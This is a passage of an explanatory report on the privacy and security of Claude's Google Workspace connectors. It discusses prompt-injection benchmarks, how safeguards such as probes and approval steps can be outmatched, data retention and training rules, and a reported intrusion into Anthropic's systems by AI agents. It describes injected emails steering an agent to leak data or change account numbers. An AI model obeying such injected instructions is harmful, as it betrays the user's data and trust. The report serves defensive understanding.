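| Connector that can send email | Yes | Emails, invitations and shared files | Email to any address |

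The read-only connector alone is the safest of these setups, because Claude can only answer the user. Private data could still leak if the answer included a link with that data in its address and the user clicked it. An attacker could also change the answer, for example by getting Claude to report the wrong bank account for an invoice.

Adding web access meets the third condition. Private details can end up in a web search by accident, as can happen with Research, or because an attacker made Claude include them. A request for a web page can also send them to whoever runs the website. Some users have had this combination since April 2025.

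Since August 18, 2026, the Gmail connector has met all three conditions by itself. Claude's other tools may have met them earlier, because Claude could already create calendar events, and an invitation can carry text to a guest outside the company. Sharing a Drive file with an outsider also sends data out.

An attacker might also want Claude to trash files or create a filter that hides invoices, and Claude can do either without sending anything to anyone. Anthropic therefore describes the risk more broadly than theft and considers any agent exposed if it can read private data and act for the user.

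Researchers have demonstrated data theft through Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and other assistants, including Anthropic's iPhone app. According to Willison, the companies promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

A company can do this only for its own product. Willison worries mainly that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources. Priya could block every Gmail tool that sends email and still meet all three conditions by adding a connector that posts messages somewhere else.

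### What Google advises

Google warns about prompt injection in its guide to the Workspace MCP servers. An application connected through them can read, change and delete data in the user's account, so hidden instructions in an email could let an attacker do the same. Google advises people to connect only applications they trust, avoid using those applications to process material from unverified sources, and review every action.

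The advice about unverified sources is hard to follow with email because Priya usually doesn't know which messages a search will return until Claude has read them. She can reduce the risk by making narrower requests. "Summarize Tom's emails from this week" brings in far less text from strangers than "Summarize my inbox," although an attacker could have taken over Tom's account.

Reviewing Claude's actions depends on people paying attention, and most of the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment let a dangerous command through. Review also doesn't help when an attack only changes a summary, because there is no action to review.

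### How well models resist on their own

Developers train models to treat instructions in retrieved text as information, not commands. The security company Gray Swan tests how well this works, using attacks from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and the attack stayed concealed. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike someone emailing a stranger, participants could see the model's whole conversation.

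For its benchmark, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts, according to the Fable 5.1 system card:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

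The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

The benchmark covers coding, calling tools, and operating a computer through its screen. Calling tools is closest to what Claude does with a Google account, and in that category Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0% even after 15 attempts. Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for the Gmail or Calendar connector.

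These results are encouraging, but Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. In its own figures, for example, Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September it was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. The new attacks probably explain most of the increase.

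More capable models aren't always more resistant to these attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), an independent benchmark from October, found that attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 but 8.4% with the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. In the Gray Swan competition, a model's family and training also mattered more to its resistance than its general ability did.

Anthropic has released two models since Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the figures for Fable 5.1 are for the previous version of Fable.

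### Independent tests

Rates are higher in some independent tests. *LivePI* (2026) tested five models as agents, with 50 cases per model in which the attack arrived by email. One type of attack was meant to make the agent summarize private messages and forward the summary to an outsider. Across the five models, the email attacks succeeded in 2%, 6%, 6%, 12% and 20% of cases, or 23 of 250 overall.

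These rates are rough because they come from only 50 cases. The best model's 2% is a single success, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 11%.

Attacks placed in group chats worked on all five models, even though the models resisted most of the email attacks. *LivePI* attributes this at least partly to how the agent handled chat messages. The software around a model can therefore matter as much as the model, and a low attack success rate for Claude in one product may not carry over to another.

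*INFUSE* covers more models and many kinds of harm. On average, its attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time when graded by a model and 15.4% when graded by simpler automatic checks. These runs had no added defenses and included some old models, such as Claude 3 Haiku, so the average is probably too high for anyone using a current Claude model.

### How small risks add up

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

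1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In an earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. For ten attempts, the formula gives:

1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 = 38.2%

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a measured rate of 33.6%, so the formula was fairly close. But for 100 attempts the formula gives 99.2%, while the measured rate was only 63%.

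The formula overestimates here because the attempts aren't independent. Some situations are much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because a real attacker may learn from each failure and write a better email.

Suppose an attacker sends the same malicious email to 1,000 people who have Claude read it, and the attack works 0.1% of the time. On average, one person will be affected, whether or not the attempts are independent. But because similar models would be reading identical text, the attack might well fail for nearly everyone or work on many people at once.

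### Scanning what Claude retrieves

Anthropic also uses scans called probes to flag tool results that appear to contain injected instructions before Claude acts on them. Auto mode adds a second check on the actions Claude is about to take, so an attack has to get past both.

Anthropic runs probes in many of its products, including Claude Cowork, but doesn't say whether they cover ordinary chats with the Gmail connector. The table shows how much safeguards helped Fable 5.1. The safeguard in the first three tests was probes alone, while the browser test used auto mode, which includes probes.

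| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success rate without safeguards | Success rate with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

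In both coding tests, the probes reduced the success rate by more than three-quarters. But against the stronger attacker, they reduced the number of vulnerable scenarios only from 38 to 36. Probes make each attempt less likely to work, but an attacker with 200 attempts can usually still find one that does.

These coding tests are much harsher than real life. Gray Swan had trained the automated attacker on the same scenarios used in the tests. A stranger emailing Priya doesn't know how she has set up Claude or what she will ask, and 200 suspicious emails would probably attract attention.

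The browser test was more favorable to Claude in one respect, because the attacks came from testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the attacker didn't adapt them to Fable 5.1. Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, or more if attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

The way Anthropic's safeguards interact also created a weakness. Fable 5.1 has filters for cybersecurity and biology, and when one is triggered, an older model may answer even though the user selected Fable 5.1. In the coding tests without probes, all the successful attacks came from requests that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered this way. In Gray Swan's tool-use scenarios, the filters sent fewer than 10% of requests to an older model, so this probably matters less for email.

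Other companies also combine defenses. Meta's LlamaFirewall uses one model to detect attacks and another to audit what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, the two models together reduced attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark whose tasks include managing an inbox and a calendar. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting, a technique that sets untrusted text apart from the user's instructions.

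Two layers help most when they fail in different situations. Suppose the probes miss 22% of attacks, as they roughly did in the coding tests, and the check on actions misses 7%, as it did in Apollo Research's tests after Anthropic strengthened it. If the failures were independent, the share of attacks that got past both would be:

22% × 7% = 1.5%

The two figures come from different tests, so this is only an illustration. The real share could be higher because an attacker can design an email to get past both checks.

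### Restricting tools and asking for approval

Restricting tools is more dependable than training or scanning because it works even if Claude tries to follow the attacker's instructions. If Priya has blocked Claude's tools for sending, replying and forwarding, a malicious email can't make Claude use them.

To prevent theft, however, she would also have to block file sharing and event creation, turn off web search, and disconnect anything else that can send data out. Few people would want to work like this all the time, but it's reasonable for a single task that involves a lot of email from strangers, such as sorting a public support inbox.

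She could then start a new chat to write her replies, with the sending tools back on. This works best if she describes what she wants in her own words, because pasting in Claude's summary of the support inbox could also bring in an attacker's instruction.

Requiring approval lets a user keep the tools, but she has to notice the attack. If Claude asks to forward a month of messages to an address she has never seen, she will probably refuse. She could more easily miss an extra link or a changed account number in a reply to a real client. If she asked only for a summary, any request from Claude to send or share something is a warning sign, however ordinary it looks.

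If Auto mode is on, she may not get a request at all, and the automated check would have trouble spotting the altered reply.

### Whether prompt injection can be solved

Many security experts doubt that companies can fully remove this flaw from current models. Willison argued in June 2025 that nobody knew a fully reliable way to prevent it, and that a product that stops 95% of attacks would get "a failing grade" in web security. This is because attackers can keep trying until one attack gets through. Two months later, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

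Anthropic's recent statements are more optimistic. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic employee Boris Cherny as writing that "Opus 5 is very hard to prompt inject successfully." In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

Models have improved a great deal since Willison and Schneier wrote in 2025, and attacks are now harder than Willison described. But models still read instructions and untrusted text as one sequence of tokens, so the basic problem remains. In Anthropic's tests, success also depended heavily on the attacker. Without probes, Gray Swan's earlier attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of coding attempts, while the stronger one succeeded in 90.93%. With probes, the stronger attacker still succeeded in 18.21% of attempts, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

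Layered defenses probably make the risk manageable for most people, who are more likely to receive a mass-mailed attack than one written for them. This is less true for a company's finance director or a lawyer with confidential cases, because an attacker might spend weeks on a single inbox. It makes sense for them to assume that an attack will eventually get through, and to block any tool that could then do serious damage.

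## What happens to the data Claude retrieves

When Claude reads an email, Anthropic gets a copy of it. For example, if someone with a Pro plan asks Claude about payroll vendors' quotes and Claude opens one, Google sends that email over an encrypted connection. Anthropic then stores it, encrypted, on its own servers as part of the chat. The original stays in Gmail.

If Priya later deletes the email in Gmail, the copy in the chat remains until she deletes the chat. A Google Doc that she adds to a chat, however, stays linked to Drive, so if she loses access to the document, she can no longer view its contents in the chat. The rest of the conversation stays, including anything Claude wrote about the document.

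### How long Anthropic keeps it

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their history immediately, and Anthropic deletes it from its back-end storage within 30 days. If Priya deletes her chat on December 1, the stored email should be gone by December 31. The table combines the retention periods in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers individual plans, and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, which covers business plans.

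| Data | Individual plans | Team and Enterprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Chat that the user lets Anthropic use for training | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form | No such period listed |
| Chat that safety systems flag as breaking Anthropic's rules | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 for the safety scores | The same |
| Data associated with feedback, such as a thumbs-down | 5 years | 5 years |

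Anthropic can also keep chats longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to combat violations of its rules. On individual plans, it can also keep them longer to resolve disputes. It doesn't give a separate retention period for backups, so it's unclear whether the 30-day limit covers them.

Users can easily trigger the feedback rule without realizing it. If Claude gets the price wrong and Priya clicks thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the data associated with her feedback, which may include the vendor's email, for five years. It's safer not to rate answers that draw on confidential messages.

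Claude might also save a detail from the chat to its memory. Since July 2026, this memory has consisted of separate entries, which users can edit or delete in Claude's settings. Deleting a chat may not delete an entry that came from it.

On Enterprise plans, Anthropic keeps data indefinitely unless the organization sets its own retention period, according to *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. If an administrator shortens that period from a year to 90 days, saving the change immediately schedules everything older than 90 days for permanent deletion. Deletion can take several days, but Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on this delay to reverse a mistake.

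Some companies have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't retain their data. This agreement doesn't cover the Gmail connector in ordinary Enterprise chats, which have standard retention according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic also requires at least 30 days of retention by default for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so that it can detect misuse spread across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception for eligible business customers.

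### Whether Anthropic trains on it

Anthropic says that it doesn't train its models on data from the Gmail, Drive and Calendar connectors. But if someone on a consumer plan has allowed Anthropic to train on their chats, it may train on any text they copy and paste from these services, and on Claude's responses that include specific information from the connectors.

The same sentence can therefore fall on either side of the line. If Priya has allowed training, the rule applies to the vendor's offer as follows:

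| Where the offer of $9 per employee appears | Can Anthropic train on it? |
| --- | --- |
| In the email that the connector retrieves | No |
| In Priya's message, after she pastes it from Gmail | Yes |
| In Claude's answer | Yes |
| In Claude's answer in an incognito chat | No |

The exception is broader than it may seem, because people connect Gmail so that Claude will repeat details from their email. Anthropic can train on Claude's one-line summary of the price in a vendor's email, though not on the email's greeting, signature and sales pitch.

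Anthropic has become more explicit about this. In 2025, it said only that pasted text and Claude's responses would "follow standard data handling policies", without explaining them. The current exception names only consumer plans, so it doesn't apply to Team and Enterprise.

Priya can turn the training setting off at any time, and Anthropic will then leave her old and new chats out of future training. If she deletes a single chat, Anthropic will leave that chat out too. But neither step removes anything from a model that Anthropic has already trained or is currently training. If she turns the setting on, it covers new chats and any old ones she resumes, so adding a question to last year's chat about a medical bill could make that chat available for training.

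### What Google requires

Google's API Services User Data Policy applies to every application that requests users' data through Google's APIs. Google has more rules for Workspace, which also cover its MCP servers, and can cut off access for an application that breaks them.

An application may request Gmail access only for approved purposes, which include AI-generated summaries. Its developer can't sell the data or use it for advertising or credit decisions. The developer's employees can't read the data unless the user agrees to let them see specific messages, the law requires it, or they need to for security, such as to investigate abuse. They can also use anonymized, aggregated data for internal operations.

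Anthropic says its staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when safety systems flag it, and a log records each time they do. But Anthropic describes these safeguards for companies that previously had zero data retention, so they may not all apply to Priya's chats.

Google also prohibits applications from using Workspace data to create, train or improve an AI model "beyond that specific user’s personalized model". It lists no exception for users who consent.

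Anthropic's basic rule is not to train on what the connectors retrieve, which is consistent with this ban. Text that Priya pastes into Claude herself is probably fine too, because it doesn't pass through Google's API.

Training on Claude's answers is harder to reconcile with the ban. Google applies its restrictions to "data derived from" its sensitive and restricted scopes. If this phrase includes text that a model writes from an email, training on Claude's summary of the vendor's offer would break Google's rule, even with Priya's permission. If it means only the data that Google sends to the application, the summary is new text that Anthropic can use.

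The broader reading seems more likely, because otherwise a company could avoid the ban by having a model paraphrase every email. Anthropic doesn't explain on its help page how its exception fits with Google's policy. It might also filter out such responses in practice, since it says only that it "may" use them.

### Whether Claude retrieves only the minimum

Anthropic says Claude accesses a user's data only when a question or request requires it, and retrieves "the minimum information needed". Anthropic made the same promise in 2025.

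The promise can't be literally true of each email search. Claude needs only one sentence to find the $9 offer, but a typical search could send Anthropic snippets of 60 messages and the full text of nine. Claude can't know which message it needs until it has looked at some others, so "minimum" can only mean a reasonable effort to keep searches narrow.

The promise is also about how the model behaves, and Google doesn't enforce it. The `gmail.readonly` scope lets Claude read every message in the account. Google tells developers to request only the permissions their current features need, and not to "future proof" their access. Anyone can compare the consent screen with Claude's features, but the comparison shows only what Claude could retrieve.

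Claude's citations list the emails it used, but not every email it read. Google says Workspace administrators can review logs of OAuth events, but it suggests this for diagnosing failed connections. Those logs may not show which messages an application opened.

An outsider could still test the claim fairly well. Paid users can add their own MCP servers to Claude, so a researcher could build one with an invented mailbox, ask Claude questions with known answers, and record every message it requested. If Claude opened nine messages when only one contained the answer, the researcher could check how many other models, or a person doing the same search, opened. This would test which messages the model requests, but not anything else Anthropic's own Gmail connector might do.

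### People who never agreed

When a user connects Gmail to Claude, Google asks only the account holder for consent. The people who write to that user haven't agreed to let Claude read their messages, and most will never find out that it has. The same is true of meeting guests, whose names and addresses Claude sees in calendar events, and of the co-authors of shared documents.

People who email a Claude user don't control that user's training setting. Suppose Tom, a budget manager, emails Priya that he will be away for surgery until March, and she asks Claude who can cover for him. If she allows training, Anthropic may use Claude's answer, which could mention the surgery. Anthropic would de-identify it, but a sentence about a budget manager being away for surgery until March might still identify Tom to his coworkers.

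In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people like Tom some protection. It covers any information about an identifiable person, whoever holds it. Someone who uses Claude for purely personal email is exempt, but the company that provides the service isn't.

If Priya uses Claude for work, her employer is normally the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data and is responsible for doing so lawfully. The employer doesn't necessarily need Tom's consent. It can rely on a legitimate interest, such as handling correspondence efficiently, unless Tom's interests and rights outweigh it. Stricter rules apply to health information, which an inbox is likely to contain.

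The employer also has to tell people how it uses their data, including data it got from someone else, although it doesn't have to contact each person if that would take disproportionate effort. It needs a contract that limits what Anthropic can do on its behalf. If the use is likely to put people at high risk, the employer must assess that risk beforehand.

When Anthropic trains on consumer chats, it is pursuing its own purpose, so it needs its own legal basis for using Tom's data. Priya's permission doesn't count as Tom's consent.

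Tom can ask the employer for a copy of the data it holds about him, which could include Claude chats, and in some cases he can have that data deleted. But he has to know or suspect that the chats exist, and somebody has to find them. Priya can protect him more easily by keeping the training setting off and deleting chats about other people's private matters once she no longer needs them.

### Controls for businesses

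Enterprise plans have several controls over stored data and records of use. The Compliance API lets a company connect Claude to the security and compliance software it already uses. Anthropic announced integrations with several such products on May 21, 2026. Customer-managed encryption keys let the company make its stored data unreadable by withdrawing the keys. The company can also export audit records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting information about what software does.

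Anthropic says all three controls also cover the add-on for Docs, Sheets and Slides, but promises this only on Enterprise plans. The coverage matters for a company that has to keep records of AI use, because an employee might use Claude only in the sidebar and never open the Claude app.

These controls help a company find out what happened and manage the stored copies after Claude retrieves an email, but none of them keeps email from reaching Claude. Even if the company uses its own encryption keys, Anthropic's systems have to decrypt an email before the model can read it.

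Healthcare organizations in the United States must also follow HIPAA, a law that protects patients' health information. Anthropic has offered a HIPAA-ready version of its Enterprise plan since January 2026. Since July 14, 2026, eligible administrators have been able to review the required contract, download a guide and turn on the HIPAA configuration without going through Anthropic's staff.

It's unclear whether the HIPAA configuration covers the add-on. Anthropic's list of Enterprise controls that apply there doesn't include HIPAA, but it's introduced with "such as", so it may be incomplete. Anthropic also allows Fable 5.2 and similar models only in certain configurations under the HIPAA contract. A hospital should therefore check that both the add-on and the model are covered before anyone opens a patient's file in the sidebar.

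### The October 2026 intrusion

On October 26, 2026, a security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had gotten into some of Anthropic's internal business systems. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. Cathedral did the work under an Anthropic program that lets outside researchers look for flaws and report them.

The agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) says Cathedral reported reaching meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. The 12 hours cover only the successful part of the search. Anthropic says the researchers first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to Le Monde Informatique's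 *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*.

The fullest account of the customer data in those systems is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's coverage. Anthropic said the systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, along with basic user account records. It said the researchers didn't reach customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, its AI systems' code or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

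The emails Claude retrieves are stored with customers' chats, so they were very probably not exposed. The evidence for this is mainly Anthropic's own statement, but nothing in the press accounts of Cathedral's draft report contradicts it. Those accounts don't mention the OAuth credentials that give Claude access to users' Google accounts, but sales and HR software would be an unlikely place to keep them.

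Google requires developers to report any known or suspected unauthorized access to systems that store Google data, and to do so before making any public statement. If the business systems held no such data, this rule didn't apply. Anthropic informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it.

The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Cathedral called it a warning for American companies because weaknesses in ordinary business software had exposed a leading AI developer. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, hadn't fully followed the program's rules, and hadn't disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

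Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's invitation, said the researchers had found a significant problem. According to 凤凰网, he called outside applications connected to company systems a common risk, but thought Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. A business that connects Claude to its employees' Gmail takes on the same kind of risk, with Anthropic as the vendor.

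Anthropic said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). It also said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. If someone did, the contact details could help them write convincing fake emails to Claude's customers.
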